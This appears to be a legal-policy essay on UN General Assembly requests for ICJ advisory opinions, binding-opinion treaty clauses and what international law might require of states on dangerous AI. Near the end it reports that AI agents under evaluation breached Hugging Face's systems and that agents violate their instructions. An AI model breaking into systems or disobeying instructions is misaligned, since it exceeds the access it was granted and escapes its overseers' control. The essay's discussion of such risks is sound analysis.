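Micronesia, Nauru and Palau voted with the United States in 2003, 2008 and 2024. Human Rights Voices' *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) lists them among the twelve opponents in the 2024 vote. The United States defends Micronesia and Palau and gives them aid under long-standing agreements. Their votes may reflect that relationship, but this does not mean anyone threatened them. Nauru voted the same way without such an agreement.

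The 2022 request is better evidence of how support can fall between the committee vote and the final vote. It passed in committee in November by 98 votes to 17, with 52 abstentions. By the final vote on 30 December, it had lost eleven supporters and gained nine opponents. Ukraine had voted yes in committee but stayed away from the final vote, after Netanyahu telephoned President Zelensky. The nuclear request also met more opposition in the full Assembly than in committee. Opponents can use the committee vote to see which states to lobby before the final one.

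Pressure can also stop a request from reaching a vote at all, which is probably what makes it most effective and hardest to document.

### Palau's unfinished climate request

On 22 September 2011 Palau's president, Johnson Toribiong, asked the Assembly to seek an opinion on climate change. IISD (2011) reports that the Marshall Islands joined the call. The proposed question was whether states must ensure that greenhouse gas emissions from activities under their control "do not damage other States".

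Palau recruited a panel of legal experts to help reach agreement on the wording. At a press conference in February 2012, Grenada's ambassador, Dessima Williams, said the campaign was not meant to blame major emitters. The panellists admitted that support so far was "measured" and that some governments feared interference with the climate talks, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Request for International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2012). Many delegations, including that of the United States, had asked for clarification.

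By November 2012 the coalition had 33 countries, including Germany, Ireland and Switzerland, but the request never came to a vote. *Inside the System, Outside the Box* (Beck and Burleson, 2014) cites a news report from that month that the islands feared the United States and China might cut off their aid. Co-author Stuart Beck was Palau's ambassador to the UN during the campaign.

Thirty-three sponsors could have put a draft before the Assembly, and under its voting rule they might have won. But Palau wanted an answer that would guide everyone, and a narrow victory over the largest emitters would have been a poor start. Governments had also agreed in December 2011 to negotiate a new climate treaty by 2015, so the worry about disrupting talks carried more weight then than it did after they concluded the Paris Agreement.

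### How Vanuatu reached consensus

The successful campaign began in 2019 with law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu. Their organisation, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, wanted an opinion on climate change and human rights, focused on present and future generations. The students lobbied Pacific governments, and in 2021 Vanuatu announced that it would seek the opinion. Pacific leaders endorsed the plan in 2022.

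Vanuatu then assembled a core group of 18 states to draft and promote the resolution. The group, which White lists in full, was an unusual mix that included Bangladesh, Singapore, Vietnam and Morocco, the oil producer Angola, and industrial countries such as Germany and Portugal. Germany had abstained on the Chagos request, and New Zealand, also in the group, had voted against it. Micronesia had opposed several of the requests on Israel but sponsored this one.

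The final text suggests where the compromises lay:

- **Whose duties.** The questions covered all states and accused none by name. EJIL: Talk!'s *Might or Right?* suggests that this made consensus possible, because governments did not have to take sides.
- **Human rights.** The students' original focus became one part of a much wider inquiry, alongside the climate treaties, the law of the sea and the duty to prevent environmental harm.
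- **Past harm.** Vulnerable countries kept the second question, on legal consequences. It mentioned small island states and future generations, but set no starting date for responsibility and did not mention compensation.
- **Money.** The preamble expressed "serious concern" that rich countries had not yet met their promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance. The questions themselves did not ask whether they had to pay it.

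The sponsors submitted the draft on 1 March 2023, and the Assembly adopted it four weeks later. The draft's 132 co-sponsors made up more than two-thirds of the Assembly's members. Any government could still have demanded a vote, but it would have lost publicly to a coalition led by small island states. Neither the United States nor China objected, though the United States recorded its concern that a court case might not help diplomacy.

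Palau had also tried to avoid blaming anyone, so careful wording alone does not explain why only Vanuatu succeeded. Vanuatu had better timing, a much broader group of sponsors and an opponent that had the least to lose by staying silent.

### A request about the Security Council veto

In September 2025 Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, proposed asking the Court what legal limits apply when a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes action on genocide or crimes against humanity. By the start of 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!, no other state had explicitly backed the idea.

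Many governments want restraint in the use of the veto. More than 130, including France and Britain, have endorsed a code of conduct under which Security Council members promise not to vote against credible resolutions to stop mass atrocities. In a debate in November 2025, Liechtenstein spoke for 56 states that support closer Assembly scrutiny of vetoes. According to EJIL: Talk!, a simple majority for a request is realistic if the question concerns the Charter in general and leaves out particular conflicts.

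That forecast seems plausible, though the climate method will be hard to repeat. Every state emits greenhouse gases, but only five have a veto, so even the most general wording would single them out. France and Britain can support voluntary restraint without wanting judges to say the law requires it. India and Egypt may prefer to concentrate on reforming the Council's structure, and sympathetic governments may abstain to avoid angering a permanent member. Opponents would also have a good opportunity to revive the two-thirds dispute, because the question concerns how the UN decides on peace and security.

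### Does the size of the vote affect the opinion?

A divided vote does not legally prevent the Court from answering a request. The Court made this clear in the nuclear case, despite Judge Oda's complaint about the "lack of a meaningful consensus" behind the request. Critics of the 2022 request made a related argument in JUSTICE, quoting Judge Kooijmans's remark that the Court "does not function in a void" and urging the judges to consider the partiality of the bodies and states that had sponsored the request. The Court answered that request too.

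A weak vote for a request has not prevented strong support for the resulting opinion. The request for the 2004 opinion won 90 votes, and the Assembly's later demand that Israel comply with it won 150. Support rose from 94 to 116 on Chagos and from 87 to 124 on the occupation. These comparisons are rough because the resolutions differ in content, but many governments had evidently objected to asking the Court, not to the legal position it then took. For example, Spain and Norway abstained on the 2022 request, but Spain's government and Norway's state pension fund later acted on the opinion.

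By contrast, the Assembly requested the climate opinion by consensus in 2023 but adopted the follow-up resolution by a vote of 141 to 8, after the United States lobbied against it, partly through a State Department cable seen by Al Jazeera. States can also support a follow-up resolution with reservations. When the Assembly welcomed the opinion on aid to the Palestinian territories in December 2025, Russia supported the text but stressed that advisory opinions cannot create legal obligations by themselves (United Nations, 2025).

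The Assembly's vote after an opinion has occasionally carried legal weight. In its 2021 ruling on the Maldives, the special chamber of the law of the sea tribunal noted that Britain had missed the six-month deadline the Assembly had set for leaving Chagos, and said this strengthened its finding against the British claim. The chamber did not rely in the same way on the 94 votes for the original request.

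## Treaties that make advisory opinions binding

A majority in the General Assembly can obtain an advisory opinion but cannot make it binding. States can make an opinion binding by agreeing in advance, in a treaty, to accept the Court's answer as decisive. Such clauses exist mainly for international organisations, which cannot be parties to contentious cases. They also avoid most arguments about consent, because a state that accepts one has consented before any dispute arises. The Court has given one opinion under the best-known clause, in a case about a Malaysian lawyer, and Malaysia eventually complied.

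### Section 30 and its relatives

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946), which the General Assembly approved in February 1946, protects the organisation's buildings, property and staff from interference by governments. Under Section 30, a dispute between two states about the convention goes to the Court as a lawsuit, unless they choose another method. If the dispute is between the UN and a member, "a request shall be made" for an advisory opinion on any legal question involved, and the opinion "shall be accepted as decisive by the parties".

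Section 30 does not specify who requests the opinion. The Secretary-General has no power to request one, so the Assembly or another authorised body, such as the UN's 54-member Economic and Social Council, must vote to do so.

Other treaties and statutes have used the same device:

| Instrument | What it covers | Who sends the question | Opinions so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN immunities convention (1946), section 30 | Differences between the UN and a member | An authorised UN body | One, in 1999 |
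| Drug trafficking convention (1988), Article 32 | Disputes involving a regional organisation such as the European Union | The Economic and Social Council, after the organisation asks through a UN member | None |
| Vienna Convention on treaties with international organisations (1986), Article 66 | Whether such a treaty conflicts with a rule that no treaty can override, such as the ban on genocide | The Assembly, the Security Council or an authorised organisation | None |
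| Statute of the UN staff tribunal, 1955–1995 | Challenges to the tribunal's judgments | A committee of member states | Three |
| Statute of the International Labour Organization's staff tribunal, 1946–2016 | Challenges to the tribunal's judgments | The organisation that employed the staff member | Two |

Under Article 66, if nobody agrees to request the opinion, any party to the dispute can go to arbitration instead, so a hostile majority in the Assembly cannot leave the dispute without a remedy. But 35 states must join the 1986 convention before it enters into force, and it had not reached that number by early 2025.

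The staff tribunals heard employment cases brought by officials who could not sue the UN in national courts. The International Court of Justice left the tribunal's judgment standing in all five reviews. But the judges criticised the procedure, especially the labour organisation's version, which let the employer but not the employee challenge a judgment. They repeated that criticism in 2012, when a UN agricultural fund tried to overturn an award to a dismissed employee. The UN had already abolished its procedure in 1995, and the labour organisation abolished its own in 2016.

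An advisory opinion can bind parties that have promised each other, in a separate agreement, to follow it. Some lawyers have found this odd. The Court has answered that the binding force comes from the agreement and that the judges still give an ordinary opinion. A government that ignores a decisive opinion breaks the treaty in which it made the promise, but the winning party cannot turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter, which covers only judgments.

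### Mazilu and Romania's reservation

In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, its Romanian member, to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at its 1987 session, and Romania said he had had a heart attack. Mazilu wrote to the UN that the authorities were refusing to let him travel and pressing him to give up the report.

The convention protects experts on missions for the UN, but Romania denied that this covered a part-time rapporteur living in his own country. When it joined the convention, Romania had also made a reservation (a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself) to section 30, rejecting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and the rule that an opinion is decisive.

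In May 1989 the Economic and Social Council asked whether the convention applied to Mazilu. Romania replied that it had not consented. The judges found that the reservation did not prevent them from answering, because the Council had used its general power under Article 96 of the Charter and had not mentioned section 30. They also found no compelling reason to decline, since the Council wanted advice on whether the convention applied and had not asked them to settle the whole dispute.

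On 15 December 1989 the Court advised unanimously that Mazilu was protected, even against his own government and even when he was not travelling. Romania's reservation kept the opinion from binding Romania but did not stop the Court from giving it. A revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week later, before it became clear whether the government would let Mazilu leave.

### Cumaraswamy and the Malaysian courts

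Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine article about lawsuits in Malaysia quoted him as suggesting that some businesses had been able to influence the courts. Two companies sued him for defamation and claimed 30 million ringgit each, then about $12 million. Three more suits followed in 1997.

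The Secretary-General declared that Cumaraswamy had spoken as rapporteur and was immune. The Malaysian foreign minister gave the trial court a certificate that left out this finding, and the judge declined to stop the case. In August 1998 the Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether the convention protected Cumaraswamy and what obligations Malaysia had. It was the first request to cite section 30. Malaysia had made no reservation to that section and acknowledged that the answer would be decisive.

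The opinion of 29 April 1999 ruled on the specifics of the dispute. The judges held by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune for the words in the interview and that the Malaysian courts should have decided the question of immunity at the outset. They held by thirteen to two that the government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding and now had to send them the opinion. All fifteen agreed that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any of the costs the Malaysian courts had imposed.

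The judges also held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption of immunity, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. The companies still had a remedy, because the convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle claims against it.

In July 2000, more than fourteen months later, the High Court in Kuala Lumpur struck out one of the suits and treated the opinion as binding on Malaysia. A judge who had previously seen only the Secretary-General's view now had an answer that Malaysia had promised to accept. This is good evidence that the device can work, but it comes from only one case, and compliance required little of the government. Malaysia had to let some private lawsuits fail, but did not have to give up territory, change its defence policy or release a prisoner.

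### Israel and the UN relief agency

The Assembly used its general power, rather than section 30, to request the 2025 opinion on Israel's obligations. Its resolution nevertheless noted that "a situation may exist in which a difference has arisen" between the UN and Israel over the convention. Jordan (2025) discussed this "difference of views" in a chapter of its written statement arguing that nothing should stop the Court from answering.

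Israel could not have used Romania's defence because, according to the International Court of Justice, it had joined the convention in 1949 without any reservation. The judges also quoted section 30 as the procedure to follow if a disagreement about immunity remains after the UN has investigated a government's complaint.

Less than three months later, Secretary-General António Guterres threatened to take that route. In December 2025 Israeli authorities had entered the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. Israel's parliament had then barred companies from supplying the agency with water, electricity and banking services. Arab News' *UN could take Israel to top court* (2026) reports that Guterres told Prime Minister Netanyahu in a letter that Israel must reverse these measures or face referral to the Court under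 the 1946 convention. The letter was dated 8 January, according to Nichols' *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court* (2026). Israel's ambassador replied that his government was "not fazed".

No request under section 30 appears to have followed. On 25 August 2026 Israeli forces took over another UNRWA site, a vocational training centre at Kalandia. Guterres condemned the takeover as contrary to the convention, but he did not mention the Court in the statement reported in Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026).

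The votes to request a binding opinion were probably available, since 137 states had supported the 2024 request. The more likely reason for not seeking one is that it would have added little. The judges had already advised that UNRWA's premises are inviolable, and Israel had rejected their advice. A section 30 opinion would also have covered only the convention. It could have addressed the compound, the training centre and the agency's staff, but not Israel's wider duty to let food into Gaza.

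An opinion that bound Israel might still be worth having, because the judges would have to give fuller reasons than they did in 2025. A critique on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that the 2025 opinion never properly answered Israel's claim that a host state may revoke immunities when UN staff abuse them, and that the judges looked less closely at the facts of alleged abuse than they had in 1999. The first criticism is slightly unfair, because the judges wrote that a member "has no right unilaterally to revoke" immunities, though they gave little reasoning. Section 30 also appears to let another party to the convention sue Israel for a binding judgment, if it can show that it has its own dispute with Israel about the convention.

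### The arms control agencies

Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has been able to ask the Court about legal questions within the scope of its activities. Either its general conference of all members or its smaller board of governors can make the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the two equivalent bodies of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a similar power, but only if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The OPCW is not on the Court's list of authorised agencies. The 1996 test-ban treaty has the same provision for an organisation that will exist only when the treaty enters into force.

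Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever requested an advisory opinion. An opinion requested under these provisions would usually be non-binding, because they allow the organisation to request one but do not oblige anyone to accept it. The IAEA does have a clause modelled on section 30 that makes opinions decisive, but it is in a separate agreement on the agency's own immunities.

The agencies have had questions suitable for the Court. In 2007 Iran announced that it would no longer follow a rule requiring it to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend the rule unilaterally. They disagreed about what an agreement meant, and few facts were in dispute. The IAEA's board did not go to the Court, and in 2010 the Security Council declared that Iran was bound by the rule. Members of the OPCW disagreed for years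 about whether police may use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. They settled the question in December 2021 by a vote of 85 to 10.

In both cases a political body answered the question without waiting for judges. Governments on these bodies may also prefer to keep control of the outcome, and a legal opinion is of little use when the dispute is about what a state is hiding.

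### A clause for an AI treaty

Suppose that states conclude a treaty on the most powerful AI systems and create an agency to inspect data centres. The drafters would have models to hand. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), a reprint by the Union of International Associations, notes that governments have often copied the UN's immunities conventions when they set up new organisations. A clause that covers the whole treaty, and not only immunities, could read as follows:

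1. If the Agency and a Party disagree about the interpretation or application of this Treaty and have not settled the matter within six months, either may demand an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on any legal question involved.
2. The Agency's Council shall send the question to the Court within 60 days of the demand. If the two sides cannot agree on the wording, the Council shall send both versions.
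3. Until the UN General Assembly has authorised the Agency to request opinions, the Council shall ask the Assembly to make the request.
4. The Agency and the Party shall accept the opinion as decisive.
5. If the question has not reached the Court within a year, or the Court declines to answer it, either side may take the dispute to binding arbitration.
6. No Party may make a reservation to this Article.

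Suppose the treaty requires each party to declare every data centre above a certain computing capacity and to admit inspectors. One state has five buildings, each just below the limit, and links them to train a single AI model. The agency counts them as one data centre, but the state counts five. Either can demand an opinion, and the Council has to send the question to the Court even if most of its members would rather not offend that state. If the judges agree with the agency, the state has to declare the buildings and let the inspectors in.

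A rival government could not use this clause and would need a separate one on lawsuits between states. The company that owns the buildings could not ask for an opinion, and a state outside the treaty would have no obligations under it. The agency could not use the clause to ask what international law in general requires on AI. If the agency suspected that the state had a sixth building and the state denied it, the agency would need evidence from inspectors or satellites before a legal opinion would be useful.

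Without paragraph 6, a state could weaken the clause in several ways:

- **It rejects paragraph 4.** This is close to Romania's position. The judges could still say that the five buildings count as one, but the state would not have promised to accept their answer.
- **It rejects the whole article.** The agency would lose arbitration too. It could still get a non-binding opinion if another article gave it a general power to ask, as the IAEA has, so the drafters should include one.
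- **It excludes any site that it considers essential to national security.** The state could then put the five buildings under its defence ministry and decide for itself that the clause did not apply.

The security exclusion is the most damaging, and paragraph 6 would not stop states from negotiating it into the treaty itself. A treaty can ban reservations and still be widely accepted, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them for its articles and has 193 parties. But its provision on advisory opinions does not make the opinions binding, so states gave up little by accepting it.

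The two countries that matter most for AI have been wary of such clauses. China made a reservation to section 30 when it joined the immunities convention, and it opted out of both the lawsuit and advisory procedures in the drug trafficking convention. The United States opted out of that convention's lawsuit clause, but it accepted section 30 when it joined the immunities convention in 1970. This suggests that it might agree to a clause limited to the agency's premises and inspectors. Such a clause would protect an inspector whom a government arrested or sued, but it would not settle disputes such as whether five linked buildings are one data centre.

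## What existing law could require of states on dangerous AI

No treaty yet governs the most powerful AI systems, so if the International Court of Justice were asked about them today, it would have to rely on general rules developed in disputes about mines, pollution and war. It could say with confidence that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It could probably also say that a state must act when it knows that someone on its territory is using AI to violate another state's rights. It would have much less law to rely on if asked whether governments must stop companies from building systems that humans might lose control of.

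"Dangerous AI" covers three kinds of harm here:

- **Autonomous weapons** select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.
- **Misuse across borders** occurs when, for example, a criminal group in one country uses AI to break into hospital computers in another.
- **Loss of control** occurs when people cannot dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This follows the definition in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release by a new UN expert body.

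### Autonomous weapons

The Court could repeat much of what it wrote in 1996, when it held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. Few governments would object, because the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that this law applies to autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot reliably direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this could rule out weapons that go on learning after activation, because nobody can predict what they will do. Before using any other autonomous weapon, a commander must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which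 it is active. A naval officer can do that for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea, but it is far harder for a drone that hunts soldiers in a town, because soldiers gain protection from attack as soon as they surrender or are wounded.

The judges would probably not find a general ban on autonomous weapons in existing law. Armed forces already use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, and the ICRC counts ordinary landmines as a simple form of autonomous weapon. The ICRC has good reasons to want a new treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, but governments that oppose a ban would cite its request as evidence that the law does not yet contain one. An opinion would therefore probably resemble paragraph 2D of the nuclear opinion, on which all fourteen judges agreed, perhaps with a firmer statement about unpredictable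 weapons.

### A state's duty to control its territory

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible because it had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

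In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply this duty to AI. They describe due diligence as a "patchwork" of separate duties to take care, and do not claim that international law has one general rule. On their reading of Corfu Channel, a state must take all necessary steps against harmful acts that it knows, or should know, come from its territory, even if private individuals commit them. One of their examples is the use of social media algorithms to spread disinformation about another country's elections. They suggest that states may have to carry out impact assessments, test AI systems, keep humans involved, monitor the systems in use and regulate them.

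The Corfu Channel duty works best against misuse that a government knows about. If a gang in country A uses AI agents to attack hospitals in country B, A's government cannot ignore the attacks once B's government has sent it the evidence.

The duty is harder to apply if the gang is outside A and only the company that developed the AI is based there. If the system runs on servers in A, B can still argue that the gang is using A's territory, though A's government may not know about it. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, the gang can run a copy on its own machines, and nothing harmful happens in A. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that developers who release models this way cannot monitor how people use them or intervene.

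The judges could rely on firmer rules for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its parties to prevent anyone from developing such weapons on their territory, and in 2004 the Security Council required all states to pass and enforce laws against private groups acquiring them. Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply whatever tools the makers use. They do not specify how far a government must go in controlling a general-purpose AI model that could help someone develop these weapons.

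The Corfu Channel duty is hard to apply to loss of control. Albania knew of a particular minefield and could have warned ships about it. A government may know that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions, but it doesn't know of a particular danger until an agent misbehaves, and by then it may be too late. Some lawyers also read the 1949 judgment narrowly and think Albania had to give a warning only because the British ships had a right to pass through the strait. It is unclear which state's rights an agent violates if it breaks into a foreign company's computers on its own.

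### Whether the duty to prevent harm reaches AI

The customary duty to prevent significant harm is more promising because it requires a state to act before harm occurs. In its climate opinion, the Court extended that duty from cross-border pollution to global environmental concerns, but not beyond the environment.

There is some support for going further. The tribunal that held Canada responsible for smelter fumes in 1941 referred to injury to people and property as well as to territory. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft rules on hazardous activities covered harm to "persons, property or the environment". But those rules never became a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. The Court has also been careful about moving duties of prevention from one field to another. When it held in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica,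 it said it was not setting a general rule for all duties of prevention.

On this basis, the judges could plausibly extend the duty to an AI system that triggers an explosion at a chemical plant across the border, because the harm is physical and the victims are of a kind the 1941 tribunal would have recognised. Extending it to stolen data or a manipulated election would be a much bigger step. Whether it covered loss of control would depend largely on what damage the judges thought an uncontrolled system might do.

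### What cyber operations suggest

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. This is close to the Corfu Channel duty, but the experts called it a voluntary, non-binding norm. The General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus.

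States have since divided over whether due diligence is an obligation in cyberspace. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands as governments that say it is. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that customary law contains such a rule.

Many scholars side with the first group. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, argues that the duty to prevent harm is a general customary rule that applies online and covers both non-physical harm and harm that builds up from many small incidents. He acknowledges that some states have pushed back because they worry about their capacity to comply or about excessive security measures.

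In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen predicts that some governments will apply the climate opinion's reasoning to cyberspace, and he warns against it. If the Court's "stringent" standard applied there, states would have to monitor their networks and regulate private companies that many of them have left alone. A duty to notify and consult other states would probably have ruled out Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Jensen points out that the Court confined its reasoning to the environment. He adds that the Tallinn Manual, an influential study by international experts of the law on cyber operations, recognises a much more limited duty, which does not require a state to prevent harm or monitor its networks.

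Legal duties are often inconvenient, so Jensen's warning about the consequences does not disprove the duty. States' own statements are better evidence of whether it exists. If governments write down a rule and call it voluntary, judges will struggle to find the *opinio juris* needed to treat it as binding.

States have said much less about due diligence and AI, so the outcome would depend on the judges' method. If they reasoned mainly from the Court's earlier rulings, as in the climate case, they could conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI. If they looked for state practice specific to AI, they would find little of it, and they would see that the United States, where many leading developers are based, has resisted a similar duty for cyberspace.

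### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the most ambitious case that states already have to act. They argue as follows:

1. Many experts believe that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but nobody can rule it out.
2. International law has a precautionary principle for uncertain dangers. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, if there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.
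3. States have since applied precaution to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology, and the principle was always partly about protecting human life. It is therefore a general principle of international law and covers AI.
4. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to. In 2011 judges of the law of the sea tribunal held that a state would fail in its due diligence if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks".
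5. Because the threat crosses borders, states must also co-operate against it.
6. Under human rights law, the right to life requires governments to protect people from threats, so they have to regulate AI.

The evidence for the article's opening claim is weaker than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, and add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or more. But the respondents judged only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The 10 percent figure comes from a different survey, in which about half the respondents gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and the median answer was 5 percent. The mistake weakens the argument little, because even a 5 percent chance would be alarming.

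The claim that precaution applies outside environmental law is much easier to challenge, and Druzin and colleagues cite contrary authorities in their footnotes. Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. The treaties said to show its spread bind only their parties, and some permit precaution without requiring it. The WTO agreement on food safety, for example, says that a member "may" adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient. Governments that want to block imports need this permission, but it does not oblige any government to regulate AI.

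The step from permission to obligation has a similar problem. In the 2011 case, states that sponsored deep-sea mining already had a treaty duty to prevent damage by their contractors. In a 2009 case about a Romanian gold mine that used cyanide, the European Court of Human Rights used precaution to interpret an existing right. In the climate opinion, the ICJ treated precaution as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm. In each case, precaution determined how carefully the state had to perform an existing duty, but did not create the duty. So the argument depends on whether the duty to prevent harm or the right to life already covers AI.

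If one of them does, then under the precautionary principle governments could no longer excuse inaction by saying that experts disagree. But the principle does not specify what they must do. Critics, including the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that it can forbid regulation and inaction alike, since both carry risks. Slowing AI down might delay new medicines, for instance. The Rio Declaration's version is also limited to cost-effective measures. A court could probably require states to assess the danger and pass some rules, but it is hard to see how it could derive a duty to pause AI development from these materials.

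Governments could also claim they are already complying. Druzin and colleagues criticize existing rules for not addressing extinction. Since they wrote, the European Union has published a code of practice that asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and California has passed a law that makes large developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks.

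### The right to life

The right to life may be the better basis, because it has never been limited to the environment. The main treaty protecting it is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says that states must take precautions against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. It says that a state can break this duty even if nobody dies, and that the duty also covers people abroad if activities in the state's territory affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

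Both leading AI powers could resist this. The United States joined the covenant in 1992 but rejects the committee's view on people abroad. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The ICJ gives the committee's interpretations great weight but doesn't have to follow them.

It is also uncertain whether human extinction by AI counts as reasonably foreseeable. The European Court of Human Rights often asks whether there was a "real and immediate" risk that the authorities knew or should have known about. Such a risk would be easier to show for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals than for a superintelligent system that nobody has built.

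The European court has been stricter about dangerous industries. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that governments must regulate the licensing, supervision and safety of such sites. An official warning about AI might make it harder for a government to claim it could not have known. But the experts in Istanbul had identified a particular site and a well-understood gas, and no expert can yet be so specific about loss of control of AI.

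### A duty to co-operate

Judges might agree most easily on a duty to co-operate, because it requires the least of states. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution.

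A duty to cooperate on AI, similar to the one in the ICJ's climate opinion, could require governments to tell each other about serious incidents and to discuss common safeguards in good faith. Some of the sources the court used for that duty, such as the UN Charter, are not confined to the environment, but AI has no equivalent of the many environmental treaties it also cited. A government that attended talks but shared little could probably claim to have complied.

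### How the evidence compares with climate change

The climate judges had far more law and science to work with than judges would have on AI.

| | Climate change in 2025 | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties | A framework convention, the Paris Agreement and many related treaties | A Council of Europe convention of 2024 on AI and human rights, which does not specifically address extinction |
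| Harm | Already happening, and scientists can measure it | Some misuse and some incidents, with the worst harm still to come |
| Probability | Scientists agree that human activity has warmed the planet | Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all |
| Scientific body | A panel founded in 1988, whose summaries governments approve line by line | A panel appointed in 2026, whose findings governments do not approve |

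The General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025 and, according to the United Nations, appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and may not prescribe policy. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. It also describes an AI model finding a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The panel is less certain about biological misuse, finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

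In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that such failures could spread across borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

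These findings probably amount to "plausible indications of potential risks", which is enough for precaution to apply if a duty to prevent the harm exists. The panel also complained that proof may arrive too late for governments to act, which is much the same reasoning that led states to adopt the precautionary principle. But the findings would not justify the strict standard that the Court applied to climate change, because that standard rested on a danger that no participant in the proceedings disputed. A government could also say that it had never accepted the panel's conclusions, which was much harder to say about climate science.

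The judges could not rely on the panel for autonomous weapons, because the Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military AI. They may soon have more evidence on the other dangers. The panel's next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the website for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

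## Whether the Assembly could ask about AI, and what an answer would do

As of early December 2026, no government or campaign appears to have proposed that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice about dangerous AI. The Assembly could probably pass such a request, because most of its members already vote for resolutions on military AI and abstentions do not count as votes. It is less clear that members should want to, because the Court has taken between seven months and two and a half years to answer recent requests and might find that existing law requires little of states on loss of control over AI.

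### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal concerns autonomous weapons. At least one legal scholar has argued that the Court should rule on them, in a lawsuit or an advisory opinion, before they fully replace human soldiers. An advisory opinion is more realistic, because a lawsuit would need the consent of the state being sued.

The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior UN officials, proposed a different route in 2023, urging a country or group of countries to have the Assembly ask the International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. They wanted the plan to draw on the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argued that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise.

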